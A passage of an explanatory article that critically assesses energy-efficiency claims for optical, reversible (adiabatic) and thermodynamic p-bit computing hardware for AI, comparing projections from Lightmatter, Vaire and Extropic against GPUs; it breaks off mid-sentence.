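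### Why larger matrices cost less per multiplication

Suppose the weights of a d × k matrix are already in place. To multiply a vector by this matrix, the processor loads d inputs and detects k outputs, and the light does d × k multiply-accumulates (MACs, each one multiplication and one addition). If loading a number takes energy E_load and detecting one takes E_det, the electronics use

E_load/k + E_det/d

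per MAC. When both sides of the matrix double, this cost halves. A digital chip spends about the same energy on every MAC, whatever the size of the matrix.

Longer sums also need less light per product. A detector that receives N photons on average has a random error of about √N, so 10,000 photons give a precision of 1%. The precision depends on the total number of photons, however many products contribute to it. For 1% precision, a sum of 100 products needs about 100 photons from each, and a sum of 10,000 products needs about one from each.

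The electronic costs are much larger. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, list the energy of suitable memory, converters, modulators and amplifiers. Their figures add up to about 12.4 picojoules to load a number and 8 to detect one:

| Matrix | Electronic energy per MAC | Advantage over a GPU at 300 fJ per MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 319 fJ | 0.9× |
| 128 × 128 | 159 fJ | 1.9× |
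| 1,000 × 1,000 | 20 fJ | 15× |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 2 fJ | 147× |

A large advantage therefore requires a very large matrix, but optical parts are hard to shrink. Most designs use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres, which shortens to about 450 inside silicon, and a channel much narrower than that cannot confine the light. Modulators also have to be long, because a voltage changes the light's phase only slightly over each micrometre.

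The American company Lightmatter has made the largest cores so far, which hold 128 × 128 weights. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres with its control circuits, which comes to about 0.02 square millimetres per weight. At the transistor density that Zhu and colleagues give for modern CMOS, a bare 16-bit multiplier with 4,800 transistors would be about 440 times smaller than that. A 10,000 × 10,000 core at Lightmatter's density would cover about 2 square metres. Optical processors can make up some of the difference by running each part at a higher clock speed and with several wavelengths at once.

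Large meshes also lose too much light. In *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) calculate that a 16 × 16 mesh loses about 6.5 decibels, or 78% of its light. Sharing each input among 16 outputs reduces the power by another 12 decibels, leaving each path with about a seventieth of the original. That is near the minimum power the detectors can work with, and earlier work they cite puts the maximum mesh size at tens of elements per side.

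Lightmatter got further partly by setting the weights electrically at the detectors, so the light does not have to pass through a long chain of interferometers. A stronger laser helps only up to a point. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain listed input power among the main limits on such chips, because intense light makes silicon respond nonlinearly.

### The Optical Transformers forecast

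Anderson and colleagues asked whether optics could run large language models. Their experiment used the display of a 2016 Google Pixel phone as the light source, a liquid-crystal panel to hold the weights and a scientific camera as the detector. They ran about 10,000 dot products from a small language model, one at a time. A computer added up the camera's pixel values, and the researchers used plenty of light and averaged repeated runs to remove random noise. For the longest dot products, they kept only the 400 largest weights.

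The experiment therefore tested accuracy but not speed or energy use. It showed that the remaining errors were small enough for a language model to tolerate. Anderson and colleagues then simulated whole models with up to 416 million parameters and found that the light needed per MAC was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as theory predicts.

Everything beyond that size was a calculation for a machine nobody had built:

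| Model | Parameters | Projected advantage over an Nvidia A100 | With improved electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG, an existing model | 530 billion | 140× | over 1,900× |
| Hypothetical future model | 4 quadrillion | 8,500× | 130,000× |

The last column assumes memory that uses less energy, better converters and 4-bit arithmetic for the optical machine, but still compares it with the A100, a chip from 2020 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs would also have improved by the time these advances arrived.

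Anderson and colleagues' figure for the A100, 300 femtojoules per MAC, does not seem to overstate the GPU's energy use. The newer H100 uses about 1,400 for the whole card at its 16-bit peak. But *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) assumes only 70 femtojoules for a GPU in its simulator, which would cut the 140-fold advantage to 33-fold. Anderson and colleagues also plot a hypothetical next-generation GPU at 10 femtojoules, which would reduce the advantage to about 5-fold for the existing model and 280-fold for the future one.

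They argue that optics would still be several orders of magnitude ahead after a ten-year development period, and cite a tenfold improvement in digital efficiency every seven years. At that rate, digital chips become 27 times as efficient in ten years. The advantage for the largest model falls from 8,500 to about 320, but for the existing model it falls from 140 to 5. These figures probably understate the optical advantage somewhat, because converters and memory use most of the optical machine's energy and better electronics would improve them too. The larger advantage also depends on someone wanting to run a single dense network with 4 quadrillion parameters.

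The estimate's assumption about reuse, that the machine loads its weights once and never changes them, is harder to meet. With 10 million weights on each liquid-crystal panel, the existing model needs 168 panels for its largest layer and about 53,000 for the whole model. An owner could buy fewer panels and swap the weights, but liquid-crystal pixels typically take milliseconds to change. A machine running at 10 gigahertz could process 10 million vectors in one millisecond, so it would need very large batches to make each swap worthwhile. The inputs would also have to go through the converters again after each swap.

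Holding the weights also takes power. Anderson and colleagues assume 2 watts for a panel of 10 million pixels that does a MAC with every pixel 10 billion times a second. That is 0.02 femtojoules per MAC, ten times the 0.002 they report. The correction hardly changes the advantage for the existing model, but it would cut the advantage for the largest one from 8,500 to about 5,600. The energy per MAC also rises if panels sit idle. If the existing model's 105 layers took turns, each panel would work about 1% of the time, and holding the weights would add roughly 2 femtojoules per MAC and halve the advantage. Keeping all the layers busy with different requests would avoid this.

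Anderson and colleagues counted the converters and the memory for intermediate results, which many optical proposals leave out. They also said that existing prototypes were either much slower or much smaller than their design, and that nobody had yet combined speed, size and efficiency in one machine. The most recent hardware is still small. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted machine with nine inputs and three outputs.

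### What converters and memory take back

Tomich and colleagues cite earlier work in which data conversion and main-memory traffic often use ten times as much energy as the optical arithmetic. At that ratio, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would reduce the total by only about 9%.

Their own simulations were more favorable to optics. For a GPT-2 model reading 200 tokens, the rest of the system used 3.8 times as much energy as the optical cores. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model reading 400 tokens, the two used about the same amount. The simulations used converter and memory figures from Anderson and colleagues but a fixed 40 femtojoules for each optical MAC, so the energy per operation did not fall as matrices grew. Moving work to the optical cores cut energy use by up to half in these simulations but did not make the models run faster.

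Zhu and colleagues built a simulator, SimPhony, to compare designs with all these overheads included. They gave each design eight cores of 8 × 8 elements, 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a 5-gigahertz clock. Meshes and weight banks, the most studied designs, had large overheads. The time-multiplexed crossbar did best and used less energy per operation than Nvidia's B200. The result is encouraging, but some of the same researchers developed the winning design, and nobody has measured its advantage on a complete machine.

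In the same simulations, converters and modulators used more energy than either the laser or data movement. Their energy use rose steeply with precision, as it does for crossbars. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, laser power doubles with each extra bit of output precision and increases tenfold with each additional 10 decibels of loss.

An optical processor's laser uses power even while the processor is waiting for data. Jahannia and colleagues point out that a processor busy half the time uses about twice as much laser energy for the same job as one that never waits. Digital circuits, by contrast, can save much of their power when idle.

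LightMat-HP is an optical system designed to compute with higher precision. Gong and colleagues first tested multiplication on two modulators in series. The average relative error was 7.8% for 3-bit numbers and 16% for 7-bit numbers. They therefore used bit slicing, splitting each number into two 5-bit slices. This turns one multiplication into four smaller ones, whose results they added digitally.

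In the paper's simulation of a full system with 100 optical units, efficiency rose from 1.23 billion operations per joule (GFLOPS per watt) for 16 × 16 matrices to 39.14 for 1,024 × 1,024, because large matrices spread the fixed overhead over more work. The paper concludes that the system is more efficient than its electronic rivals, but it lists a slightly higher figure, 39.41, for the Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card from 2021.

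An H100 reaches about 1,430 billion operations per joule at its 16-bit peak, 36 times as many as the simulated machine, and Nvidia has since released more efficient chips. The H100's standard 16-bit format also stores 10 bits for the digits of each number, so precision does not explain the difference. Comparing a GPU's peak with a simulation of a real task favours the GPU, but an H100 drawing full power at a third of its peak speed would still be 12 times as efficient.

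The converters use half of the simulated machine's 170 watts and take up 56% of its area. The laser uses 12% of the power, and digital circuits for number formats and addition use 22%. The machine would cover 1,184 square millimetres, more than an H100's processor, and would perform less than 1% as many operations per second as that processor can at its 16-bit peak.

### Lightmatter and other companies

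Lightmatter built a complete processor and described it in *Nature* in April 2025. The package contains six chips with 50 billion transistors and four optical cores. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that learned to play Atari games. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* adds a small text generator trained on Shakespeare and a program that outlines pets in photographs. The company did not retrain the networks for analog hardware. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-18 was 97.8% as accurate on the processor as in 32-bit arithmetic when classifying a standard set of small images.

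Those results are a large advance over multiplying one pair of numbers at a time. To get enough precision, Lightmatter gave each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplified the analog signal before converting it to digital, to preserve small differences. It also had to give each optical component its own stabilising circuit, because temperature changes disturb the components.

The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit block format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.82 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's peak efficiency at 16 bits. The processor's control chips are made in an older 12-nanometre process. Like the H100 figure, its speed appears to be a peak, because it exactly matches four 128 × 128 cores each multiplying one vector every 2 nanoseconds. Lightmatter says one such multiplication takes 200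 picoseconds. The electronics probably account for most of the gap between the two times. If so, a faster optical core would add little speed.

Lightelligence, a company based in Shanghai, designed its processor, PACE, to keep delays short. Its 64 × 64 array completes a step in 3 nanoseconds. PACE works on Ising problems, which involve finding the best combination of linked two-way choices. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a GPU cannot save time by doing many steps at once. Dumé reports that PACE is 500 times faster than the best GPU systems at this task, while Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, report that it is two orders of magnitude faster than commercial GPUs.

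Neither ratio applies to ordinary AI work. PACE's inputs can only be light or dark, and one 64 × 64 product every 3 nanoseconds comes to 2.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of an H100's 16-bit peak. Dumé also gives 5 nanoseconds for solving an Ising problem, but two steps would take 6, so the figure more likely describes one pass through the loop. The business has still grown quickly. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lightelligence listed its shares in Hong Kong in April 2026 and that the company claims the first large-scale deployment of hybrid optical and electronic computing.

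The German company Q.ANT sells an optical processor in a rack-mounted server. The Milo Way's *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026) reports that the company claims its second generation has 50 times the performance of GPUs and uses 30 times less energy. Live in the Future also gives a factor of 50, but for matrix multiplication compared with Q.ANT's own first generation, along with a 25-fold speedup on ResNet-18 and a sixfold energy saving. Live in the Future's account is more specific and more plausible. A 50-fold gain over a slow first product could still leave the new one far slower than a GPU.

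LightGen, a chip for generating images and video, received similar coverage. Zhang's *Chinese team builds optical chip AI that is 100 times faster* compares the chip with Nvidia's "market leader". Okpara's *Light-based chip claims 100× faster, more efficient performance than Nvidia A100* (2026) identifies that GPU as the A100, which was almost six years old by then.

### Why optical links reached products first

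Lightmatter opened its announcement of the 2025 processor by saying that today's problem is "interconnecting millions of chips" and that it was fully committed to solving it. The company's main product line, Passage, uses light to carry data between chips, whereas the processor was research for later use.

Light is much easier to use for data links than for analog computing. A link carries digital bits, so the receiver only has to distinguish light from dark, and noise that would ruin an 8-bit analog product does no harm. The link needs no multi-bit converters, and errors do not build up from one stage to the next because each receiver restores a clean 0 or 1.

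Optical links also have more of an advantage over longer distances. A fast electrical signal weakens quickly in copper, so the chip needs more energy to send it further. Light in a fibre loses very little over the length of a data center, so most of an optical link's energy goes into converting signals between electrical and optical form at its two ends. In an optical processor, those conversions add overhead to arithmetic that takes little energy, whereas in a link they replace an energy-intensive electrical connection.

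Optical links also let customers keep their existing chips and most of their software. Liu and colleagues count the mismatch between noisy analog hardware and software written for digital chips among the main barriers to optical computing. However, the possible gain from links is smaller than the gains forecast for optical arithmetic, because even perfect links save only the time and energy chips spend exchanging data.

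News reports do not always distinguish between computing with light and using light to carry data. In July 2026 the *South China Morning Post* ran a story headlined *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026). The article describes a Peking University system in which light only carried the data. The arithmetic ran on FPGAs, electronic chips that users can reconfigure for a particular task, and optical transceivers linked them at 400 gigabits a second.

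HostZealot's *China Found a Smarter Way to Speed Up AI Without Faster Chips* describes a system of FPGAs that removed noise from images with a five-layer network. Each FPGA ran one layer, so data flowed through them as on an assembly line. The system finished almost 149 times faster than a GPU, although it had 11.6% of the GPU's theoretical computing performance.

The task suited the GPU badly. Even if the FPGAs ran at their full theoretical speed, the GPU must have used less than 0.08% of its theoretical speed (11.6% divided by 149). A small network that processes little data at a time could easily use so little of a GPU. Much of the speedup probably came from giving each layer its own circuit, which also works without light. To find out how much the optical links contributed, the researchers would have to run the same FPGAs with electrical links.

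## Reversible computing

A reversible computer can be built from ordinary silicon transistors and use ordinary digital signals. It recovers electrical energy that a conventional chip turns into heat, but only if its logic does not discard information.

### Why only erasure has to release heat

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* points out that an output of 0 could come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. If all four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits and the output carries 0.81. Discarding the inputs therefore erases 1.19 bits, and by the Landauer limit this must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A gate whose outputs always reveal its inputs erases nothing, so the limit does not apply to it.

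The Toffoli gate is a reversible gate with three inputs, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b. Applying the gate again restores the original c.

Rolf Landauer himself thought reversible computing was impractical, because the intermediate results would soon fill the memory and clearing them would release the heat after all. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. As Works in Progress explains, Bennett's machine computes the answer, copies it, and then runs the whole computation backwards. Here is how it could calculate the AND of three bits, a, b and d:

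1. A Toffoli gate puts a AND b into a blank scratch bit, s.
2. Another puts s AND d, which is the answer, into a blank scratch bit, t.
3. The machine copies t into a blank output bit.
4. It repeats step 2, which returns t to 0.
5. It repeats step 1, which returns s to 0.

This takes five operations instead of two, but the scratch bits are blank again and the machine has erased nothing. In general, Bennett's scheme roughly doubles the number of steps, and the scratch memory grows with the length of the computation. Running backwards more often, after each part of the computation, saves memory but repeats some steps.

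### Charging a wire slowly

Most of the heat in a logic circuit comes from charging and discharging its wires and transistor gates. When a conventional circuit connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, the full voltage drives current through the transistor's resistance R. This turns ½CV² of energy into heat, regardless of R.

Adiabatic switching uses a supply whose voltage rises gradually over a time T, so that the wire's voltage can keep up. A charge of CV flows during that time, so the current is CV/T. A current I produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

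(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

This holds when T is much longer than RC. If T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual ½CV², and doubling T halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls, the charge flows back into the supply. Engineers call it a power clock because its rising and falling voltage also times the computation.

To discharge a wire gradually, the power clock has to start at the wire's own voltage, so another part of the circuit must still record whether the wire is at 0 or 1. If the circuit has discarded that information, it can only discharge the wire abruptly. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy lost in such an erasure at CV². For one switch in a 45-nanometre process, that is 2.06 × 10^-15 joules, about 720,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

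Most adiabatic designs also carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Thornton notes that these designs charge their wires in every cycle, while a conventional circuit uses switching energy only when a value changes. If a tenth of the values change in each cycle, the adiabatic version moves at least ten times as much charge and must recover 90% of the energy to break even.

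### Leakage and the power clock

Slowing down helps only up to a point. Thornton gives the energy lost by a real adiabatic circuit as

E(T) = (RC/T) × CV² + E_fixed + P_leak × T

E_fixed is the energy some designs lose at any speed, and P_leak is the power that leaks through transistors meant to be off. A longer T reduces the first term but gives the transistors more time to leak. The total is lowest when the first term equals the leakage term. Without the fixed loss, the minimum is 2√(RC × CV² × P_leak), so cutting leakage to a quarter halves the minimum.

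The power clock has to store the energy it recovers, so designers use a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (a coil of wire) and the capacitance of the logic circuit. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4,000 fold* (2025) reports that reversible chips made at MIT in the 1990s recovered energy from their logic but lost it in the external power supply.

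About a dozen projects have made adiabatic test chips, but none has led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, argues that the main reason is poor inductors. Almost as much power flows into the reversible logic as into a conventional chip, and all of it passes through the inductors. For a 100-watt chip running at 1 gigahertz with copper inductors on top, DeBenedictis calculates a maximum gain of 6 or 13 times, depending on the inductors' shape, even if nothing else loses energy. Superconducting inductors would lose much less energy but have to stay cold. They also hold a limited amount of energy, and converting an Nvidia B200 would take hundreds of layers of them.

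### When running slowly pays

Until it reaches that floor, an adiabatic machine that runs k times slower uses about 1/k of the energy per operation. It also needs k times as much hardware to produce the same output. If hardware costs A and energy costs B at full speed, the total cost is

A × k + B/k

The total cost is lowest at k = √(B/A), where hardware and energy cost the same and the total is 2√(AB). Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, likewise finds that total cost is usually lowest when these two costs are roughly equal.

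| Slowdown k | Total if hardware is 90 and energy 10 | Total if hardware is 10 and energy 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 185 | 65 |
| 3 | 273 | 60 |
| 5 | 452 | 68 |
| 10 | 901 | 109 |

Slowing a reversible chip down doesn't reduce total cost when hardware is 90% of that cost, which is about the H100's share. When energy is 90%, running three times slower cuts the total by 40%, assuming the reversible design needs no extra hardware at full speed. If it needs twice as much hardware, the largest possible saving is 15%, and at 2.8 times as much the saving disappears. Even with no extra hardware, slowing down could cut costs tenfold only if energy made up at least 99.75% of them at full speed.

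Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, argues that part of the energy saving needs no slowdown. In Clarke's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, she explains that conventional transistors switch abruptly and then sit idle until the next clock tick, so a gradual change could use the idle time. The time available is limited because an adiabatic circuit has to fit several voltage changes into each clock period. The design in *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) needs eight steps per period, which its inventor thinks is the minimum for a circuit of that type.

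If recent trends in hardware prices and energy efficiency continued and the price of electricity stayed constant, energy would reach half of the combined cost of hardware and energy in about 22 years, starting from its share for the H100, or 11 years, starting from its share for Google's TPU v6e. Only then would running chips more slowly to save energy begin to lower the combined cost.

Slower machines are also useful only for work that can be split across many chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) names AI as the most promising use for this reason, while Earley expects little or no benefit for calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

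### The 4,000-fold claim and the Ice River chip

Michael Frank worked on the MIT chips as a student and later led research on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories. In 2024 he joined Vaire, which aims to build an AI processor almost 4,000 times as energy-efficient as a conventional one. Fanatical Futurist attributes the figure to Frank's research at Sandia and says the gain is probably 10 to 15 years away.

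The closest match in Sandia's published work is a simulation described in Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*. In an old 350-nanometre process, a simple conventional circuit would have used more than 10 femtojoules per transistor per cycle, while the adiabatic version used as little as 2 attojoules, about 5,000 times less. After allowing for the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs, Sandia claims only that it can save more than 99% of the energy, a gain of at least 100 times.

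The simulated circuits were also very slow. In a 2021 talk, Frank gave a figure of 37 attojoules for a circuit of this kind in the same process at 1 megahertz, a gain of about 270 times. If the loss falls in proportion to speed, the circuit would have to run at about 50 kilohertz to reach 2 attojoules, while an H100 runs at nearly 2 gigahertz. In an online comment posted as mikepfrank, Frank wrote that simulated savings this large assume ideal waveforms and ideal delivery of the power clock.

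Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost. A factor of 4,000 means recovering 99.975% of the energy every cycle. Earley hopes that a resonator with microscopic moving parts will eventually be 99.97% free of friction. If the resonator recovered 99.97% of the energy and nothing else lost any, the factor would be about 3,300.

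Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, is far from that. Kahn (2025) reported in May that the company expected its technology to halve the electricity needed for many computations. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August test Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives a recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, equivalent to a 29% energy saving, and 1.77 for an array of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The chip used a 22-nanometre process and ran at 500 megahertz.

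| Gain in energy efficiency | What it applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000× | Future Vaire processor | Company goal |
| About 5,000× | Simple circuit in a 350-nanometre process | Simulation |
| At least 100× | The same, with extra circuitry counted | Estimate from simulation |
| At most 6× or 13× | 100-watt chip with copper inductors | Calculation |
| 1.77× | Ice River's capacitor array | Measurement |
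| 1.41× | Ice River's adder | Measurement |

The capacitor array does no computing, yet it lost 56% of its energy each cycle. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the resonator and the circuits that drive it, and better logic alone would not bring a large gain.

Even the adder's gain of 1.41 may overstate the chip's advantage. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared the resonator with a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If that driver powered the same reversible adder, a well-designed conventional adder could have used less energy than the reversible adder did with either power source. Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area.

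Researchers have reported larger savings for separate circuits. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements of an older adiabatic design that used about five times less energy. According to Frank, Ice River's advance is putting reversible logic and a resonant power supply on the same chip.

Vaire had planned to have a product on the market in 2027. In April 2026, Peddie still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, and in November Vaire's website listed press coverage from that year but no results from a second chip. Design software has made more visible progress. Thornton's program, released in August 2026, converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. Its optional optimisation steps reduced the median energy of a set of test circuits by 9% compared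 with the program's default designs, not with conventional chips.

### Cheap energy and the limits of cooling

Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that reversible computing is unlikely to matter much on Earth because errors are harder to correct, designs are more complicated, and energy is only 5 to 10% of a data center's costs.

Correcting an error is a form of erasure, because the machine has to discard the information about what went wrong. An uncorrected error can stop the scratch bits from returning to 0 when the machine runs backwards. At ordinary voltages errors should be rare, so correcting them would use little energy. The problem is more serious for the most optimistic projections, which assume voltages low enough that thermal noise could cause errors. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible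 CMOS*, suggest that efficiency could eventually improve by up to 2,400 times beyond the end of the industry's roadmap, assuming that noise is not yet a limit.

To simplify the design, Vaire converts only the parts of a chip that use the most energy. By Amdahl's law, the remaining conventional parts then limit the gain.

Frank and Edwards respond to the point about cheap energy by arguing that chips will run into a limit on heat. The industry's 2022 roadmap allows for a 14.6-fold rise in throughput per unit of area by 2037, but energy per operation only halves. Using all of that capacity would mean cooling a chip that gives off around 5,600 watts, compared with 700 today. If the heat has to stay the same, throughput can only double.

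As the limit on heat tightens, adiabatic logic has to slow down less than conventional logic. A conventional circuit's switching power is proportional to its speed, while an adiabatic circuit's is proportional to the square of its speed, because each operation also uses less energy when it runs slower. If chipmakers stack so many layers that each can give off only a hundredth as much heat, a conventional layer has to run 100 times slower, but an adiabatic layer only 10 times slower.

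In Frank and Edwards's models, adiabatic logic had up to 21 times the throughput of conventional logic at standard voltages, and up to 104 times with the voltage optimised. However, the 21-fold gain occurs at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An H100 gives off nearly 500 times as much heat per unit of area, so a chip would need almost 500 such layers to give off the same amount, and the gain would be worthwhile only if the layers were cheap.

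Frank's long-term economic argument also depends on cheap hardware. Conventional computing must use a minimum amount of energy per operation, but he sees no clear limit to how far manufacturing costs can fall. If energy still costs 90 and hardware falls from 10 to 0.1, a conventional machine costs about 90, while a reversible one running 30 times slower costs 6, provided leakage allows it to run that slowly. If hardware stays at 10, the reversible machine costs at least 60, which it reaches by running three times slower.

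Some users already pay far more for energy or cooling than a data center does. Splitting Infinity and Frank both mention space as an example. DeBenedictis expects chips that control quantum computers to be one of the first markets. Some of these chips work at 4 kelvin and each give off up to 165 milliwatts, which a small laboratory cooler would need more than a kilowatt to remove. The chips are already cold enough for superconducting inductors, and DeBenedictis calculates that one or two layers would be enough.

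## Thermodynamic computing

Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise to make random choices. Ordinary and reversible chips need voltages high enough to stop this noise from flipping their bits.

Generative AI needs many random choices. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random pixels and removes the noise in steps, drawing each new version from a probability distribution. A language model draws each token from a distribution over its vocabulary. Digital chips make these draws with pseudo-random numbers, which an algorithm has to calculate. In a thermodynamic computer, the circuit's own fluctuations supply the randomness, and the program sets the distribution they follow.

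### One step with two probabilistic bits

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a small circuit whose output jumps at random between +1 and −1. Its input voltage controls the fraction of time the output spends at each value. In a network of p-bits, every pattern of outputs has an energy E that depends on the couplings between the bits. The network produces each pattern with a probability proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy patterns come up most often.

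For two p-bits that tend to agree, the energy is E = −J × x₁ × x₂, where J is the strength of the coupling. The rule for updating x₁ follows from this:

probability that x₁ becomes +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−2J × x₂))

Suppose J = 1 and x₂ is at +1:

1. The circuit reads x₂ and sets the input voltage of x₁ to give a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88.
2. The output of x₁ fluctuates until it no longer depends on its old value.
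3. At the clock tick, the circuit holds x₁ at whatever value it has, which is +1 with a probability of 88%.
4. The circuit then updates x₂ in the same way, using the new x₁.

After many repetitions, the two bits agree in 88% of the samples. A digital chip can follow the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, but it has to calculate the probability, generate a pseudo-random number and compare them.

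Successive samples resemble one another, so the network needs time to produce an independent one. At J = 1, the pair switches between two +1s and two −1s about once every 8 updates, compared with about once every 400 at J = 3. A single large network that models real images well has many such barriers to switching, and can take an extremely long time to move from one kind of image to another.

### Extropic's 10,000-fold projection

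The American start-up Extropic designs chips made of p-bits. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) projected in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* that Extropic's approach could match GPUs on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. They avoided slow sampling by chaining up to eight simpler networks, each removing some of the noise from an image.

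The task was to generate small pictures of clothing like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset, with every pixel either black or white. Each network was a grid of 4,900 p-bits, most linked to 12 others. With 250 rounds of updates at about 2 femtojoules per p-bit update, one network would use roughly 2.5 nanojoules. The more detailed estimate is 1.6 nanojoules per network, or 13 nanojoules for a chain of eight networks.

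| Part of the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Random-bit circuit, 0.35 fJ per bit | Measured on a test chip |
| Circuit that adds up the neighbours' signals | Physical model |
| Wires to neighbours and clock | Calculated from wire capacitance |
| Quality of the images | Simulated on a GPU |
| Energy of the competing GPU | Measured and calculated for an Nvidia A100 |

The measured circuit therefore accounts for about a sixth of the 2 femtojoules. Jelinčič and colleagues acknowledge that their model almost certainly underestimates the energy a complete device would use, partly because it includes adjustable resistors, which do not exist as such. They report that more detailed designs usually agree with such estimates to within a factor of ten, so the gain could fall to 1,000.

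The choice of GPU figure matters about as much. On the paper's measure of image quality, where lower is better, a typical training run of the chained networks scored about 28. A conventional generator that scored 27.4 used 150 microjoules per image on the A100, about 12,000 times the chain's 13 nanojoules. Its theoretical energy use was 40 microjoules per image, which gives a ratio of 3,000. The theoretical figure assumes 32-bit arithmetic at about 20 picojoules per operation, while an H100 at its 16-bit peak uses 0.7 picojoules. Substituting the H100 figure cuts the ratio to about 100, although a real H100 would fall far short of its peak on such a small network.

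Some later accounts report the projection as an achieved result. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits Extropic with "fabricated CMOS hardware that achieves" the 10,000-fold gain. Extropic had fabricated the random-bit circuit but not the machine for which the gain was projected.

Purely theoretical estimates of the energy savings are much larger. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) simulates a device that recognises a handwritten digit using about 10^5 kT of energy, some 50 million times less than a digital network. That is 0.4 femtojoules for the whole task, only slightly more than Extropic's measured circuit uses to produce one random bit.

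### Hardware in 2026

Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop systems built around its small test chip, X0. Its first large chip is Z1, with 269,568 p-bits, each linked to 16 others. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced that the design had gone to the factory, with early access planned for 2027. In July the company signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, according to Extropic (2026).

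Z1's specifications are already less favourable than the 2025 estimates. The company now says Z1 will use 13 femtojoules per sample, which would reduce a 10,000-fold gain to about 1,500 if nothing else changed. The 2025 paper estimated that a million cells would fit on a chip 6 millimetres square. Z1 measures just under 12 millimetres a side, and its p-bits are packed about a fifteenth as densely, which raises the cost of each one. However, Z1 should sample faster, at 50 megahertz instead of the test circuit's 10.

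*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) tested a complete machine of a different design on annealing, which searches for low-energy patterns while gradually reducing randomness. The machine reached a target quality 17 to 25 times faster than a GPU and used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy, excluding the fixed overhead of each run. A machine with a twentieth of the p-bits and an overclocked processor used less than 2% of the GPU's energy. Annealing suits p-bits well, but the million-bit machine's energy saving is still thousands of times smaller than the largest projections for dedicated chips.

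### Why language models do not fit

The energy saving was far smaller than 10,000-fold even for the tiny colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. To generate them, Jelinčič and colleagues paired their simulated p-bits with a conventional neural network. This hybrid used about a tenth as much energy as a purely conventional generator of similar quality, because it still needed a neural network about a tenth the size of the one it replaced.

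Language models are a worse match for p-bits. For each token, a model does two operations per weight but makes only one random draw, so generating randomness with less energy would save almost nothing overall. To save much energy, the p-bits would have to do the multiplications too.

They can do this approximately by averaging. If a p-bit's weighted inputs add up to z, its average output is tanh(z), a function that neural networks often use. But the random error of an average over N samples can be as large as 1/√N, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples. Two bits take about 16 samples, four take 256 and eight take 65,536. Data converters limited by thermal noise similarly need four times as much energy for each extra bit.

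Wiring is another obstacle. In an ordinary neural network layer 512 values wide, every output depends on all 512 inputs. A p-bit on Z1 has only 16 couplings, and with four p-bits representing each number, it can take in four inputs.

Extropic therefore changed the model. *Z1T* (2026) describes a relative of the transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each output depends on four inputs and a simpler operation replaces ordinary attention. The company estimates that this model needs about ten times as much training computation as the smallest version of GPT-2 to predict text equally well. It extrapolated this from training runs that used at most about a fiftieth of the computation needed.

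The estimated energy saving depends heavily on how much of the machine the comparison includes:

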